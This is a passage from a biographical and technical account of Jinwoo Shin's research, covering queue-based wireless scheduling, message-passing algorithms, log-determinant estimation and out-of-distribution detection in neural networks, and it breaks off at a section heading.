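# Jinwoo Shin's career, from network theory at MIT to deep learning at KAIST

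## Doctoral work at MIT on sharing a wireless channel (to 2010)

Jinwoo Shin (신진우) is a mathematician by training who works on machine learning at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), where he holds two endowed chairs. Before joining KAIST in 2013, he worked mostly in applied probability and theoretical computer science. His best-known papers from those years concern the old engineering problem of how radios that share a channel can take turns transmitting without a central controller.

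Shin won a silver medal at the 1995 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Toronto, placing 66th with 32 points out of 42, according to the official IMO results. His KAIST biography lists bachelor's degrees in mathematics and computer science from Seoul National University in 2001 and a doctorate in mathematics from MIT in 2010. *ARC Researcher Receives MIT Award for Best Doctoral Thesis* (2010), a notice from Georgia Tech, his first postdoctoral employer, adds that he spent four years programming security software at the Korean company Penta Security Systems. Although his doctorate was in mathematics, his advisor, Devavrat Shah, was in MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science. His thesis applies tools from probability theory to a question from communications engineering.

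### The scheduling problem

Each radio has a queue of data packets to send, and new packets arrive at random. Nearby radios that transmit at the same time interfere with each other's signals. Medium access is the problem of deciding which radios transmit at each moment. In the mathematical version, each radio is a point, and two points are joined if their radios interfere. Radios that can transmit together form an independent set, which is a set of points with no two joined. Three radios in a line, where the middle one interferes with both ends, have five independent sets: the empty set, the left radio alone, the middle alone, the right alone, and both ends together.

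The aim is to keep every queue from growing without limit, but at some loads no rule can do this. In the three-radio line, the left and middle radios can never transmit at the same time, so their combined arrivals must stay below what one radio can send. The same limit applies to the middle and right radios. Loads that meet both conditions are inside the network's capacity, because some timetable of permitted sets would serve them. A rule is throughput-optimal if it keeps the queues stable at every load strictly inside capacity.

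Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides published such a rule in 1992. At each step, their "maximum weight" rule adds up the queue lengths in every permitted set and lets the set with the largest total transmit. If the three queues hold 5, 8 and 4 packets, the two end radios transmit, because their total of 9 exceeds 8. The rule does not require the arrival rates, but it takes a lot of computation. A line of 100 radios already has about 9 × 10²⁰ permitted sets, although a line is simple enough to allow a shortcut. For networks in general, finding the heaviest independent set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method runs in manageable time on every large network. Shah and Shin (2009) point out in *Randomized Scheduling Algorithm for Queueing Networks* that even a good approximation is hard to find. The rule also requires collecting every queue length in one place at every step.

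Since the Aloha system of around 1970, practical networks have instead used simple random rules in which a device treats a collision or a busy channel as a sign of congestion and waits. These rules need almost no overhead, but they had no general performance guarantee. Rajagopalan, Shah and Shin (2009), in *Network Adiabatic Theorem*, report that nobody had a throughput-optimal rule that worked without exchanging information, even for a single shared channel. The nearest result, by Johan Håstad, Tom Leighton and Brian Rogoff, covered only users with the same arrival rate. Researchers had also built distributed versions of maximum weight, but these needed a lot of communication. One, by Eytan Modiano, Shah and Gil Zussman, took on the order of n³ messages among n radios to compute a single schedule. In his thesis, Shin set out to get the guarantee of maximum weight from a rule about as simple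 as Aloha.

### The algorithm

The rule fits in three steps:

1. Each radio has its own random clock, which ticks on average once per unit of time, independently of the others. Between ticks the radio stays as it is, transmitting or silent.
2. At a tick, the radio checks the channel. If any neighbour is transmitting, the radio stays silent until its next tick.
3. If the channel is free, the radio transmits with probability W/(1+W), where W is a number that rises with the length of its queue. Otherwise it stays silent.

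A radio with W = 4 takes 80% of its free opportunities, and a radio with W = 100 takes 99% of them. (The papers write W as the exponential of a "weight", which comes to the same thing.)

Suppose for a moment that the W of each radio never changes. The set of transmitting radios is then a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Left to run, this chain settles into a long-run distribution, a fixed share of time for each permitted set, and a short argument gives the shares. When its neighbours are silent, a radio switches on with probability W/(1+W) and off with probability 1/(1+W), so a move on is W times as likely as a move off. The two flows balance only if the set that includes the radio is W times as probable as the same set without it. It follows that each permitted set has a probability proportional to the product of the W's of its members. For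 the three radios in a line, all with the same W, the products add up to 1 + 3W + W²:

| Radios transmitting | Product | Share of time at W = 4 | Share of time at W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3% | 0.01% |
| Left only | W | 14% | 1% |
| Middle only | W | 14% | 1% |
| Right only | W | 14% | 1% |
| Both ends | W² | 55% | 97% |

The best set, in which both ends transmit, has probability W²/(1+3W+W²). When W is large, the radios spend nearly all their time in this set, which is the one maximum weight would pick, even though no device lists or compares the sets. Physicists and statisticians had used this kind of chain, called Glauber dynamics, for decades to draw random samples from collections too large to list.

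In a real network, however, W changes as the queues do. The effect depends on the chain's mixing time, the number of steps it needs to get close to its long-run distribution. Suppose the weight is the queue length Q, so that W = e^Q. A radio that holds the channel with 20 packets waiting would give it up at a given tick with a probability of about one in 485 million. Its queue would run down long before the chain settled, changing the distribution that the chain was approaching. Rajagopalan and colleagues simulated this choice and found the network clearly unstable.

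Their remedy was to make the weight change very slowly with the queue length Q, as log log(Q + e), where e is the base of natural logarithms. W is then log(Q + e). At a queue of a million packets, W is about 13.8, and one more packet changes it by about one part in 14 million. For a given network, the mixing time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the longest queue. When queues are long, the chain's actual distribution therefore stays close to the long-run distribution for the current weights, even though the weights keep changing. This is the "network adiabatic theorem" of the title. The name comes from a theorem in quantum mechanics, which says that a system that starts in its lowest-energy state stays in that state if conditions change slowly enough.

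This argument fails when queues are short, because even a double logarithm changes quickly near zero. One packet arriving at an empty queue raises W by 31%. The algorithm therefore puts a floor under every radio's weight, and the floor depends on the length of the longest queue in the network. To estimate that length, each radio broadcasts one number to its neighbours in each time slot. It then takes the largest of its own number and theirs, subtracts one, and uses its own queue length instead if that is larger. With n radios, the estimate is never above the true maximum and never more than 2n below it. Rajagopalan and colleagues regarded the floor as a device for the proof. They conjectured that the rule is stable without it, saw almost no difference in simulation, and recommended that practitioners leave it out. Shah, Shin and Tetali returned to access rules of this kind in *Medium Access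 using Queues* (2011).

### The stability theorem

Shah and Shin's version of the theorem covers any pattern of interference and any load strictly inside the network's capacity. Under the rule above, the queues and the schedule together form a "positive Harris recurrent" process. Roughly, this means that from any starting point the network returns to a region of bounded queues within a finite expected time, and that it has a single long-run distribution. The result in the SIGMETRICS paper with Shreevatsa Rajagopalan is slightly weaker, because the load must lie within a fraction 1 − 2ε of capacity, where ε is a small constant the designer fixes in advance.

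The proof combines all the queue lengths into one number that grows with them, and shows that this number falls on average whenever the queues are long. The adiabatic theorem implies that the transmitting set carries almost as much total weight as the best possible set, up to a constant that depends on the size of the network. Because the load is below capacity, service then outweighs arrivals.

The theorem assumes that packets travel a single hop and then leave the network. It also assumes that at most one packet reaches each radio per time slot, independently of everything else and at a constant average rate. A radio that wins the channel with an empty queue must transmit anyway, so that its neighbours can detect it. Finally, every radio must detect a neighbour's transmission the instant it begins. This last condition is the hardest to meet in practice, because signals take time to travel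 and two radios can start in the same brief interval. *Efficient Queue-Based CSMA with Collisions* (Shah and Shin, 2010) adapted the algorithm to delayed or imperfect sensing. CSMA, or carrier sense multiple access, refers to schemes in which a device checks the channel before it transmits. For packets that travel over several hops, Rajagopalan and colleagues said only that they strongly believed a modified version would work.

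Shah and Shin also applied the method to a model of an optical network in which each call occupies capacity on every link of its route for a random length of time. Maximum weight does not apply there, because it might cut off calls in progress. The new rule instead generates requests for capacity on each route at random moments, more often when the route's queue is longer, and the same kind of stability theorem holds. They knew of no other stable rule for that model that used only the current state of the queues.

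### Long delays and a separate solution

Stability guarantees only that queues stay finite, so they can still reach a million packets. The proof relies on a slowly growing logarithm, which also makes the radios slow to respond. With equal queues in the three-radio example, W = 4 corresponds to about 52 packets per radio, while W = 100 would take more than 10⁴³. Suppose each end radio receives 0.81 packets per unit of time and the middle one 0.09, which puts each interfering pair at 90% of its capacity. By a rough calculation, service matches arrivals when W is about 8, or some 3,300 packets in each queue. At 95% of capacity, with loads of about 0.90 and 0.05, the same calculation gives roughly 70 million packets in each queue.

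Simulations by Rajagopalan and colleagues support the same conclusion, though only at lighter loads. On a grid of 100 radios with uneven traffic, queues stayed stable at 50, 60, 70 and 80% of capacity. The double logarithm gave smaller swings but longer queues than a single logarithm. Shah and Shin's upper bound on the mixing time also grows exponentially with the number of radios. For ten radios at W = 4, the bound is about 3 × 10²¹ units of time. The chain may settle far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

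A cleverer rule could almost certainly not avoid the delays on networks in general. Shah, David Tse and John Tsitsiklis showed in *Hardness of low delay network scheduling* (2011) that no rule with a modest amount of computation per step can keep delays low on every network, even at a small fraction of capacity, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. Their result does not rule out rules that exploit the shape of a particular network. Shah and Shin took that approach in *Delay Optimal Queue-based CSMA* (2010) and obtained short delays for networks laid out in ordinary geographic space. The objection about delay therefore weakens the case for the first algorithm as a finished protocol, but it does not affect the theorem, which is not about delay.

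Libin Jiang and Jean Walrand had independently developed a similar algorithm, which they presented in 2008. Their radios also check the channel and transmit at random, but they set W differently. Each radio gradually raises its W when packets arrive faster than it can send them, and lowers it when they arrive more slowly. W can then become large without an extremely long queue, provided that the adjustments are small enough for the chain to keep up. The first analysis assumed that it would. Rajagopalan and colleagues noted that Jiang and Walrand had not proved stability, and thought that their own techniques might provide a proof for a variant. They also argued that methods tuned to arrival rates perform poorly when those rates change, whereas a rule based on the queue responds to the actual backlog. Others later justified the assumption about the chain's speed. Members of both groups, including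 Jiang, Shah, Shin and Walrand, also wrote *Distributed Random Access Algorithm* together, which treats scheduling and congestion control jointly.

I would not call either approach clearly better on this evidence. Shah and Shin were the first with a proof that covered changes in the queues and the schedule together, which was the hard part.

### Faster chains and counting by message passing

Shin also worked on mixing time with Kyomin Jung. In *Distributed averaging via lifted Markov chains*, Jung, Shah and Shin (2009) asked how quickly the nodes of a network can compute the average of their numbers if each can exchange messages only with its neighbours. The speed depends on how fast a random walk spreads over the network. On a ring of n nodes, a walk that steps either way with equal probability often doubles back and needs about n² steps. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Radford Neal had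 already devised a faster walk. It uses two copies of the ring, moving clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other, and switches between them with probability 1/n at each step. This walk needs only about n steps, apart from a logarithmic factor, so a ring of 1,000 nodes takes a few thousand steps instead of about a million.

Mathematicians call the copying "lifting". Fang Chen, László Lovász and Igor Pak extended it to other networks with a general construction, but a bottleneck could still make the mixing time far longer than the network's diameter, the greatest distance between two nodes. Jung and colleagues relaxed the definition and obtained a mixing time proportional to the diameter for any connected network. No walk can do better, because it needs time to cross the network. Their method requires extra bookkeeping at each node, which they kept small for networks with a regular geometry.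 On a square grid of 10,000 nodes, the mixing time falls from the order of 10,000 steps to the order of 100.

Shin also worked with David Gamarnik, Shah and others on counting independent sets by message passing, an algorithm in which the nodes of a network repeatedly exchange local estimates to solve a global problem. In the line of three radios, each radio passes two numbers to the right, the number of permitted sets so far in which it is silent and the number in which it transmits. The left radio sends 1 and 1. The middle radio can be silent in 2 ways and transmit in 1, since the left radio must then be silent. The right radio can be silent in 3 ways and transmit in 2, which makes the five sets listed earlier. On a network without loops, the answer is exact. Around a loop, information returns to the node that sent it and the method counts some of it twice, so the result is an approximation.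 Shin and his colleagues proved that the approximation becomes accurate on large networks if the shortest loop is long enough.

### The thesis and its prizes

The scheduling work became Shin's thesis, *Efficient distributed medium access algorithm* (Shin, 2010). He describes its scheduling rule as the first of its kind proven to perform optimally under any pattern of interference. The thesis won a George M. Sprowls Award, which MIT gives to the best doctoral theses in computer science, although Shin's degree was in mathematics. MIT CSAIL's *George M. Sprowls Award Recipients Announced* lists four winners and schedules the presentation for spring 2011, while Shin's biography dates the award to 2010.

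The paper with Rajagopalan won two awards from SIGMETRICS, the Association for Computing Machinery's group for the study of computer performance: the Kenneth C. Sevcik student paper award in 2009 and the Test of Time Award, for lasting influence, in 2019 (ACM SIGMETRICS, *SIGMETRICS Awards*). The paper by Shah and Shin alone, *Randomized Scheduling Algorithm for Queueing Networks*, won the 2013 Best Publication Award in applied probability from INFORMS, the American society for operations research (INFORMS 2014).

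## Postdoctoral posts and the first years at KAIST (2010 to 2016)

Shin was a postdoctoral researcher at Georgia Tech's Algorithms and Randomness Center from 2010 to 2012. His thesis algorithm needed radios to exchange messages and to detect a neighbour's transmission instantly. He removed both requirements while at the center, working with his former advisor, Devavrat Shah, and the Georgia Tech mathematician Prasad Tetali.

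### Scheduling without messages

In the new version by Shah and colleagues, time runs in slots, and a radio learns only at the end of a slot whether a neighbour tried to transmit. Each radio then follows three rules:

1. If its own transmission in the last slot succeeded, it transmits again with probability 1 − 1/W.
2. If not, and no neighbour tried to transmit in the last slot, it tries with probability 1/2.
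3. Otherwise it stays silent.

As before, W rises very slowly with the queue, and a radio has to take its neighbours' W into account, but it now estimates their W by listening. A radio with W = 10 stops with probability 1/10 after each successful slot, so it holds the channel for ten slots on average, and its neighbours can count them. A single count is a poor estimate because the lengths vary so much, so each radio keeps a slow counter, A, for every neighbour. It raises A by one after a run of transmissions longer than A would predict, and lowers it by one after a shorter run.

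The hard part is converting A into an estimate of W. The estimate jumps about if the conversion function is too steep and lags behind changes in W if the function is too flat. Shah and colleagues used exp((log log A)⁴) and said they were somewhat surprised that any suitable function existed.

They proved that the rule has the same stability guarantee as the thesis algorithm. The proof was harder because the chain no longer has an exact product formula for its long-run distribution. Shah and colleagues showed that the formula still holds up to a factor that depends only on the size of the network. For three radios, their bound on this factor is 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, and the argument applies only when W is even larger. Like the earlier theorem, this one gives no useful limit on delay.

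### Independent sets on the square grid

If every radio has the same fixed W, the scheduling chain becomes the hard-core model, a standard model in physics of a gas whose particles cannot occupy neighbouring sites. Physicists write λ for W. The chain settles quickly when λ is small, but when λ is large, the particles on a square grid tend to fill either the black or the white squares of a checkerboard, and the chain rarely switches between the two patterns. In *Improved Mixing Condition on the Grid for Counting and Sampling Independent Sets*, Restrepo, Shin and colleagues (2011) asked how large λ can be while the chain still settles quickly.

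They proved that for every λ below 2.3882, the influence of distant sites on a given site decays exponentially with distance. This implies that the chain's mixing time on any region of n sites is at most on the order of n log n, and that a deterministic algorithm can efficiently estimate the weighted number of independent sets. Dror Weitz had established the previous best threshold, 27/16 (1.6875), in 2006. Numerical evidence suggests the true value is near 3.796, so the new result closed about a third of the gap.

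Weitz had unfolded the grid into a tree of all the walks that start at one site and never visit a site twice. The tree gives the exact probability that the starting site is empty. He compared it with a regular tree in which every walk can continue in three directions. The regular tree has more branches than the grid allows, because a walk that has gone north, east and south closes a square if it turns west. Restrepo and colleagues sorted the points of the tree into types and recorded how many branches of each type could follow. This gave them a thinner tree that accounts for some of these dead ends, so distant sites have less influence on the starting site.

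For radios, λ = 2.3882 means that each one uses about 70% of its free opportunities to transmit. In a busy network, W rises well above that, so the grid result does not eliminate the scheduling algorithm's long delays.

### IBM and the matching problem

Shin moved to the Business Analytics and Mathematical Sciences department of IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in 2012 and stayed until 2013. Little is public about his work there, and his KAIST biography page, *Jinwoo Shin*, names the department but no projects. His papers from the period continue his academic interests. *From Local to Global Stability in Stochastic Processing Networks* (2012), written with Antonius Dieker, concerns queues. Two papers with Michael Chertkov of Los Alamos National Laboratory and Andrew Gelfand of the University of California, Irvine, concern message passing: *Loop Calculus and Bootstrap-Belief Propagation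 for Perfect Matchings on Arbitrary Graphs* (2013) and *Belief Propagation for Linear Programming* (Gelfand, Shin and Chertkov, 2013), which carries Shin's IBM address.

A matching is a set of links in a network, no two of which share an endpoint, such as a division of people into pairs. If every link has a weight, the problem is to find the matching with the largest total weight. A common approach is linear programming, which here gives each link a number from 0 to 1 to make the weighted total as large as possible, while keeping the sum of the numbers at each point to at most 1. If every number is 0 or 1, the links with a 1 form the best matching.

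This can fail when the network contains odd cycles. In a triangle whose three links each have weight 1, a matching can contain only one link, so the best total is 1. The linear program gives every link the value ½ and reaches a total of 1.5. Jack Edmonds showed in the 1960s that adding a constraint for each odd-sized group of points removes all such fractions, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the network.

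Gelfand and colleagues identified a broad class of linear programs that message passing should be able to solve, including matching with Edmonds's constraints. Their algorithm favours the best solution more strongly as they gradually lower its "temperature". On a network of 20 points and 80 links, the algorithm first reached a fractional total of 87.5. One extra constraint reduced this to 86.5, and a second gave the exact answer, 86. They conjectured but did not prove that a suitable cooling schedule always works.

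### Arrival at KAIST and the MOBIHOC prize

Shin joined KAIST's electrical engineering faculty in autumn 2013. His main collaborator there in network research was Yung Yi. *CSMA over Time-varying Channels* (Yun, Shin and Yi, 2013) had already won the Best Paper Award at that year's MOBIHOC, a conference on mobile networks. Shin and Yi later supervised several doctoral students together, including Jungseul Ok and Hyeryung Jang.

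The earlier scheduling theorems assumed that a radio always sends at the same speed, but real channels fade and recover. Yun and colleagues let each radio adjust W to the current capacity of its own channel, and proved that only an exponential adjustment can make full use of the network. For example, a radio with W = 100 at full capacity would use W = 10 at half capacity. The exponential works because it makes the chain favour the set of radios with the largest total of weight times current capacity, as the maximum weight rule does.

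The radios must also react faster than the channels change, but hardware limits their speed. Yun and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for radios that react too slowly. If the radios form two groups with no interference inside either group, the network can still carry at least half of its maximum load, however slowly they react.

### When message passing gives the exact answer

The matching work continued at KAIST with Chertkov and two students, Sungsoo Ahn and Sejun Park. It uses a version of message passing that finds the best solution instead of counting solutions. Each message compares two totals for one side of a link: the best available if the matching uses the link, and the best available if it does not. Sujay Sanghavi, Dmitry Malioutov and Alan Willsky had shown that for matching the result is exact even on networks with loops, provided the linear program has a single best solution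 and that solution contains no fractions.

Adding constraints on odd cycles can remove the fractions from the linear program's solution, but message passing can still fail, even on a triangle. *Maximum Weight Matching using Odd-sized Cycles* (Ahn, Chertkov and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with links of weights 2, 1 and 1. With the constraint that at most one link may be chosen, the linear program has a unique and correct solution, the link of weight 2, but message passing never converges.

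Their repair replaces the three sides of the triangle with three spokes from a new central point, so choosing one side becomes choosing the two spokes that lead to its ends. The two spokes that lead to the ends of the heavy side get weight 1, and the third gets weight 0. The heavy side is still worth 1 + 1 = 2 and each of the others 1 + 0 = 1. In the old network, each side was subject to three constraints, one at each end and one for the cycle. Each spoke is subject to only two, which makes the proof of convergence work. The method works for any collection of odd cycles that share no links, as long as the linear program with the cycle constraints has a unique solution without fractions.

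Park and Shin (2014), in *Convergence and Correctness of Max-Product Belief Propagation for Linear Programming*, turned this into a general test. Message passing finds the exact answer if three conditions hold:

- The linear program has a unique solution made up of zeros and ones.
- Each variable appears in at most two constraints.
- Within each constraint, any permitted choice that differs from the right answer can exchange a few values with it, and both remain permitted.

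The third condition holds automatically when a constraint only limits a sum or difference of its variables. The test covers shortest paths, network flow, vertex cover and the travelling salesman problem, although the first condition often fails for hard problems like the last one. The number of rounds also rises when the second-best solution is nearly as good as the best.

All of these results require a linear program whose optimal solution has no fractions. Ahn, Park and colleagues (2015) removed that requirement in *Minimum Weight Perfect Matching via Blossom Belief Propagation* for the problem of pairing up every point at the lowest total weight. For example, suppose two triangles have sides of weight 1 and are joined by a single link of weight 10. A complete pairing has to use the joining link, so its total weight is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The linear program puts ½ on each of the six sides,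 for a total of 3.

Their algorithm, Blossom-BP, uses the halves to decide what to shrink. It first duplicates every link, so that message passing can represent a value of ½ by choosing one of the two copies. When it finds an odd cycle of halves, it shrinks the cycle to a single point and runs again. In the example, shrinking one triangle leaves the joining link as the only way to reach it, and the second run returns whole numbers. The algorithm then expands the triangle and pairs its two remaining points. Sometimes it has to undo an earlier shrinking, but Ahn and colleagues proved that, for n points, the number of runs is at most proportional to n². Each run is a complete run of message passing and may take many rounds. They described the algorithm as the first systematic use of repeated message passing on a problem whose linear program gives fractions.

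### Log-determinants of huge matrices

Shin's other main line of work in these years came from statistics. The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, and the logarithm of the determinant appears in the formula for the probability of data under a Gaussian model. A statistician fitting such a model must recompute this logarithm for every candidate setting of its parameters. The standard exact method, Cholesky decomposition, takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's dimension d and becomes impractical beyond tens of thousands of variables.

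Han, Malioutov and Shin (2015), in *Large-scale Log-determinant Computation through Stochastic Chebyshev Expansions*, replaced the exact calculation with an estimate. Insu Han was a KAIST student, and Malioutov, a co-author of the earlier matching theorem, worked at IBM's Watson center. For a matrix B whose eigenvalues lie between δ and 1 − δ, the estimate is

log det B ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ vᵢᵀ [c₀T₀(X) + c₁T₁(X) + … + cₙTₙ(X)] vᵢ

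where the sum runs over m random vectors vᵢ, the T's are Chebyshev polynomials, and X = (I − 2B)/(1 − 2δ) is B rescaled so that its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the coefficients c₀ to cₙ that make the polynomial a close match for the logarithm.
2. Draw a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability.
3. Compute each Tⱼ(X)v from the previous two, using Tⱼ₊₁(X)v = 2X·Tⱼ(X)v − Tⱼ₋₁(X)v. Add them up with their coefficients and multiply the result by vᵀ.
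4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with m vectors and take the average.

The polynomial turns the log-determinant into a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The method then uses the random vectors to estimate the trace without computing the matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix M with a and c on the diagonal and b elsewhere, vᵀMv is either a + c + 2b or a + c − 2b, and the average is the trace, a + c. The method only multiplies a matrix by a vector, so its running time is proportional to m × n × the number of non-zero entries. For a general invertible matrix C, Han and colleagues apply it to a rescaled CᵀC, correct for the scaling and halve the result.

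They proved that the relative error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − ζ if m is at least 54 log(2/ζ)/ε² and the degree n is on the order of √(1/δ) log(1/(εδ)). For 1% error and δ = 0.1, a degree of 14 is enough. For 1% error with 95% confidence, the bound on m requires about two million random vectors, but Han and colleagues found that about 30 gave high accuracy in practice. Eigenvalues close to zero are a bigger problem, because the logarithm falls steeply there and a polynomial needs a much higher degree to approximate it.

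| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sparse matrices, checked against exact values | up to 30,000 × 30,000 | error below 0.1% |
| Largest random sparse matrix | 30 million × 30 million, 300 million non-zero entries | 500 seconds on one desktop-class machine |
| Gaussian model on a 5,000 × 5,000 grid | 25 million variables | recovered the hidden parameter, −0.22 |
| Satellite measurements of ozone | over 6 million variables, 172,000 measurements | fitted the model and filled in the missing values |

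The timing runs used only 10 random vectors and degree 15. No exact value was available for the largest matrix, so the evidence for accuracy at that size is indirect, although the error seemed to shrink as the matrices grew.

### The turn to machine learning

Shin's laboratory at KAIST says on its website that it moved to "machine/deep learning" in 2015, and its publication record is broadly consistent with that date. KAIST's *Publications* lists four peer-reviewed conference papers by the group from 2014, all at networking or computer performance conferences, and five from 2015, three of them at machine learning and AI conferences: the log-determinant paper at ICML, Blossom-BP at NIPS (now NeurIPS), and the paper by Park and Shin at UAI. The change was gradual. Shin had already published on message passing at AISTATS in 2012 and NIPS in 2013, and he continued to write about networks with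 Yi.

Shin's first work for a machine learning audience kept much of the mathematics of his network research, including Markov chains, message passing and random sampling. In 2016, with Ok, Yi and Sewoong Oh, he used message passing to infer correct labels from the answers of unreliable crowd workers. *Synthesis of MCMC and Belief Propagation*, written with Ahn and Chertkov, used Markov chain sampling to correct the errors that message passing makes on networks with loops. NIPS chose it that year as one of 46 full oral presentations from about 2,500 submissions. Neural networks became the group's main subject later.

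Shin received three awards in 2015: the SIGMETRICS Rising Star Award, for researchers within seven years of the doctorate; the KAIST Technology Innovation Award, for research and innovation at the university; and the Bloomberg Scientific Research Award. KAIST calls him the first recipient of the Bloomberg grant programme but does not name the project it funded. In June 2016, KAIST's *News* announced his promotion to associate professor, effective that September.

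## Research on when neural networks can be trusted (2017 to 2023)

From 2017, much of the work of Shin's group concerned the tendency of image classifiers to give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. There is no class for "something else", so a picture of a house number that fits none of the ten classes still gets ten probabilities, often with one of them close to 1. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found in 2016 that networks for reading handwritten digits often gave random noise a 91% probability of being a particular digit.

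Researchers call an input "out-of-distribution" if its kind is absent from the training data. A detector gives every input a score and rejects those below a threshold. One measure of its quality is the catch rate, the share of out-of-distribution inputs it rejects when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Another is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive case (here a familiar input) above a random negative one (an out-of-distribution input). Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%.

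### Training networks to be less confident

The group came to the problem through ensembles, sets of networks whose predictions are combined. *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) started from a scheme in which each image trains only the network that already does best on it, so the networks become specialists. In a test with five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, one network recognised 99.9% of the birds and nothing else. But it also gave confident answers about trucks, so averaging the five predictions often produced the wrong class.

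Kimin Lee, the lead author and a doctoral student of Shin's, and his co-authors changed what the other networks learn. The best network for an image still learns the correct label, while the others learn to spread their probability evenly. The penalty for failing to do so is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which for K classes is

Σ (1/K) log[(1/K) / P(y)]

where P(y) is the probability the network gives to class y. With two classes, the penalty is 0 for a 50:50 prediction and about 1.6 for 99:1. An ensemble of five 20-layer networks made 14% fewer errors on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary ensemble of the same size. A side result mattered more for what followed. After training on CIFAR-10 alone, the networks also spread their probabilities widely on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, while ordinary ensembles stayed confident.

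Kimin Lee and Shin then worked with Honglak Lee of the University of Michigan and Google Brain and Kibok Lee of Michigan to produce this effect deliberately. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), a paper for ICLR 2018, they applied the penalty to a single classifier whenever its input was an out-of-distribution example. These examples were hard to choose because nobody can sample everything that a training set leaves out.

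A small experiment suggested that out-of-distribution training examples work better when they lie close to the real data. The classifier had to separate two clusters of points in a square 100 units wide. When it trained with 100 out-of-distribution points scattered over the whole square, it remained confident in empty areas near the clusters. When the 100 points came from a central square 40 units wide, it was confident only at the clusters themselves. The choice of examples also affected image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as its out-of-distribution examples detected 99.8% of house numbers, but its detection rate on LSUN, a collection of scenes, fell from 14.0% to 10.5%.

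The group therefore used a generative adversarial network to generate examples close to the training data. In such a network, a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator to make realistic images. Lee and colleagues added a term that favours images on which the classifier's prediction is nearly uniform. Combined with the push towards realism, this term leads the generator to produce images at the edge of the training data. The classifier and the generator train in alternation. The share of LSUN scenes that the detector caught rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 46.3% to 98.9% for a house-number classifier.

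### The Mahalanobis detector

The group's next detector works with an already trained classifier. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used the classifier's features, the numbers that its last hidden layer passes to the final scoring step.

Suppose there is only one feature and two equally common classes, each following a bell curve with variance 1, with means at −2 and 2. A point at 10 lies 12 units from the first mean and 8 from the second. Its log-odds for the second class are (12² − 8²)/2 = 40, so the classifier gives the first class a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Yet the point is eight standard deviations from the second mean (a squared distance of 64), where members of that class practically never occur. A point at 2, the center of the second class, has log-odds of only 8. Softmax confidence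 grows as the point moves away from both classes because softmax only compares them with each other, while the distance to the nearer mean shows whether the point fits either class.

Real networks have hundreds of features, which vary by different amounts and often vary together. The basic method takes three steps:

1. Average the features of the training images in each class c to get the class mean, μ_c.
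2. Measure how the images deviate from their own class means, and summarise this in one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes.
3. Score a new input x, with features f(x), by its distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The quantity after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It gives less weight to deviations in directions where the features normally vary a lot. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance where the variance is 4, and 16 where the variance is 0.25.

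The theoretical support is a known result about Gaussian distributions, which are bell curves in many dimensions. If the features in every class are Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The converse does not follow, and Lee and colleagues said only that the features of a softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and got about the same accuracy as with softmax.

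They then added two refinements. The first changes the input slightly before scoring it:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓM(x))

One refinement moves each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score M. In experiments, this separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. The other computes M at several depths of the network, because earlier layers were sometimes better at detection than the last one. Logistic regression sets the weight of each layer in the total.

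They tested a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, two standard designs, after training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) or SVHN. The unfamiliar images came from the other collections, LSUN and TinyImageNet, a subset of the large ImageNet collection. For comparison they used Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, which takes the highest softmax probability as the score, and ODIN, a method by Shiyu Liang and colleagues that adjusts the softmax output and also alters the input. For the ResNet with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the results were:

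| Detector | Catch rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With input noise | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| With combined layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The full detector outperformed ODIN on every pair of datasets. In one of the largest gains, the detection rate on LSUN rose from 41.2% to 91.4% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. The distance alone beat the baseline but not ODIN, so the lead over ODIN came from the refinements.

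The score also detects adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. It reached an AUROC of 95.8% against a strong attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier detector. It still reached 93.9% when Lee and colleagues tuned it only on a much simpler attack. The method can also add a new class without retraining the network, by computing that class's mean and updating the shared covariance.

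### Objections and repairs

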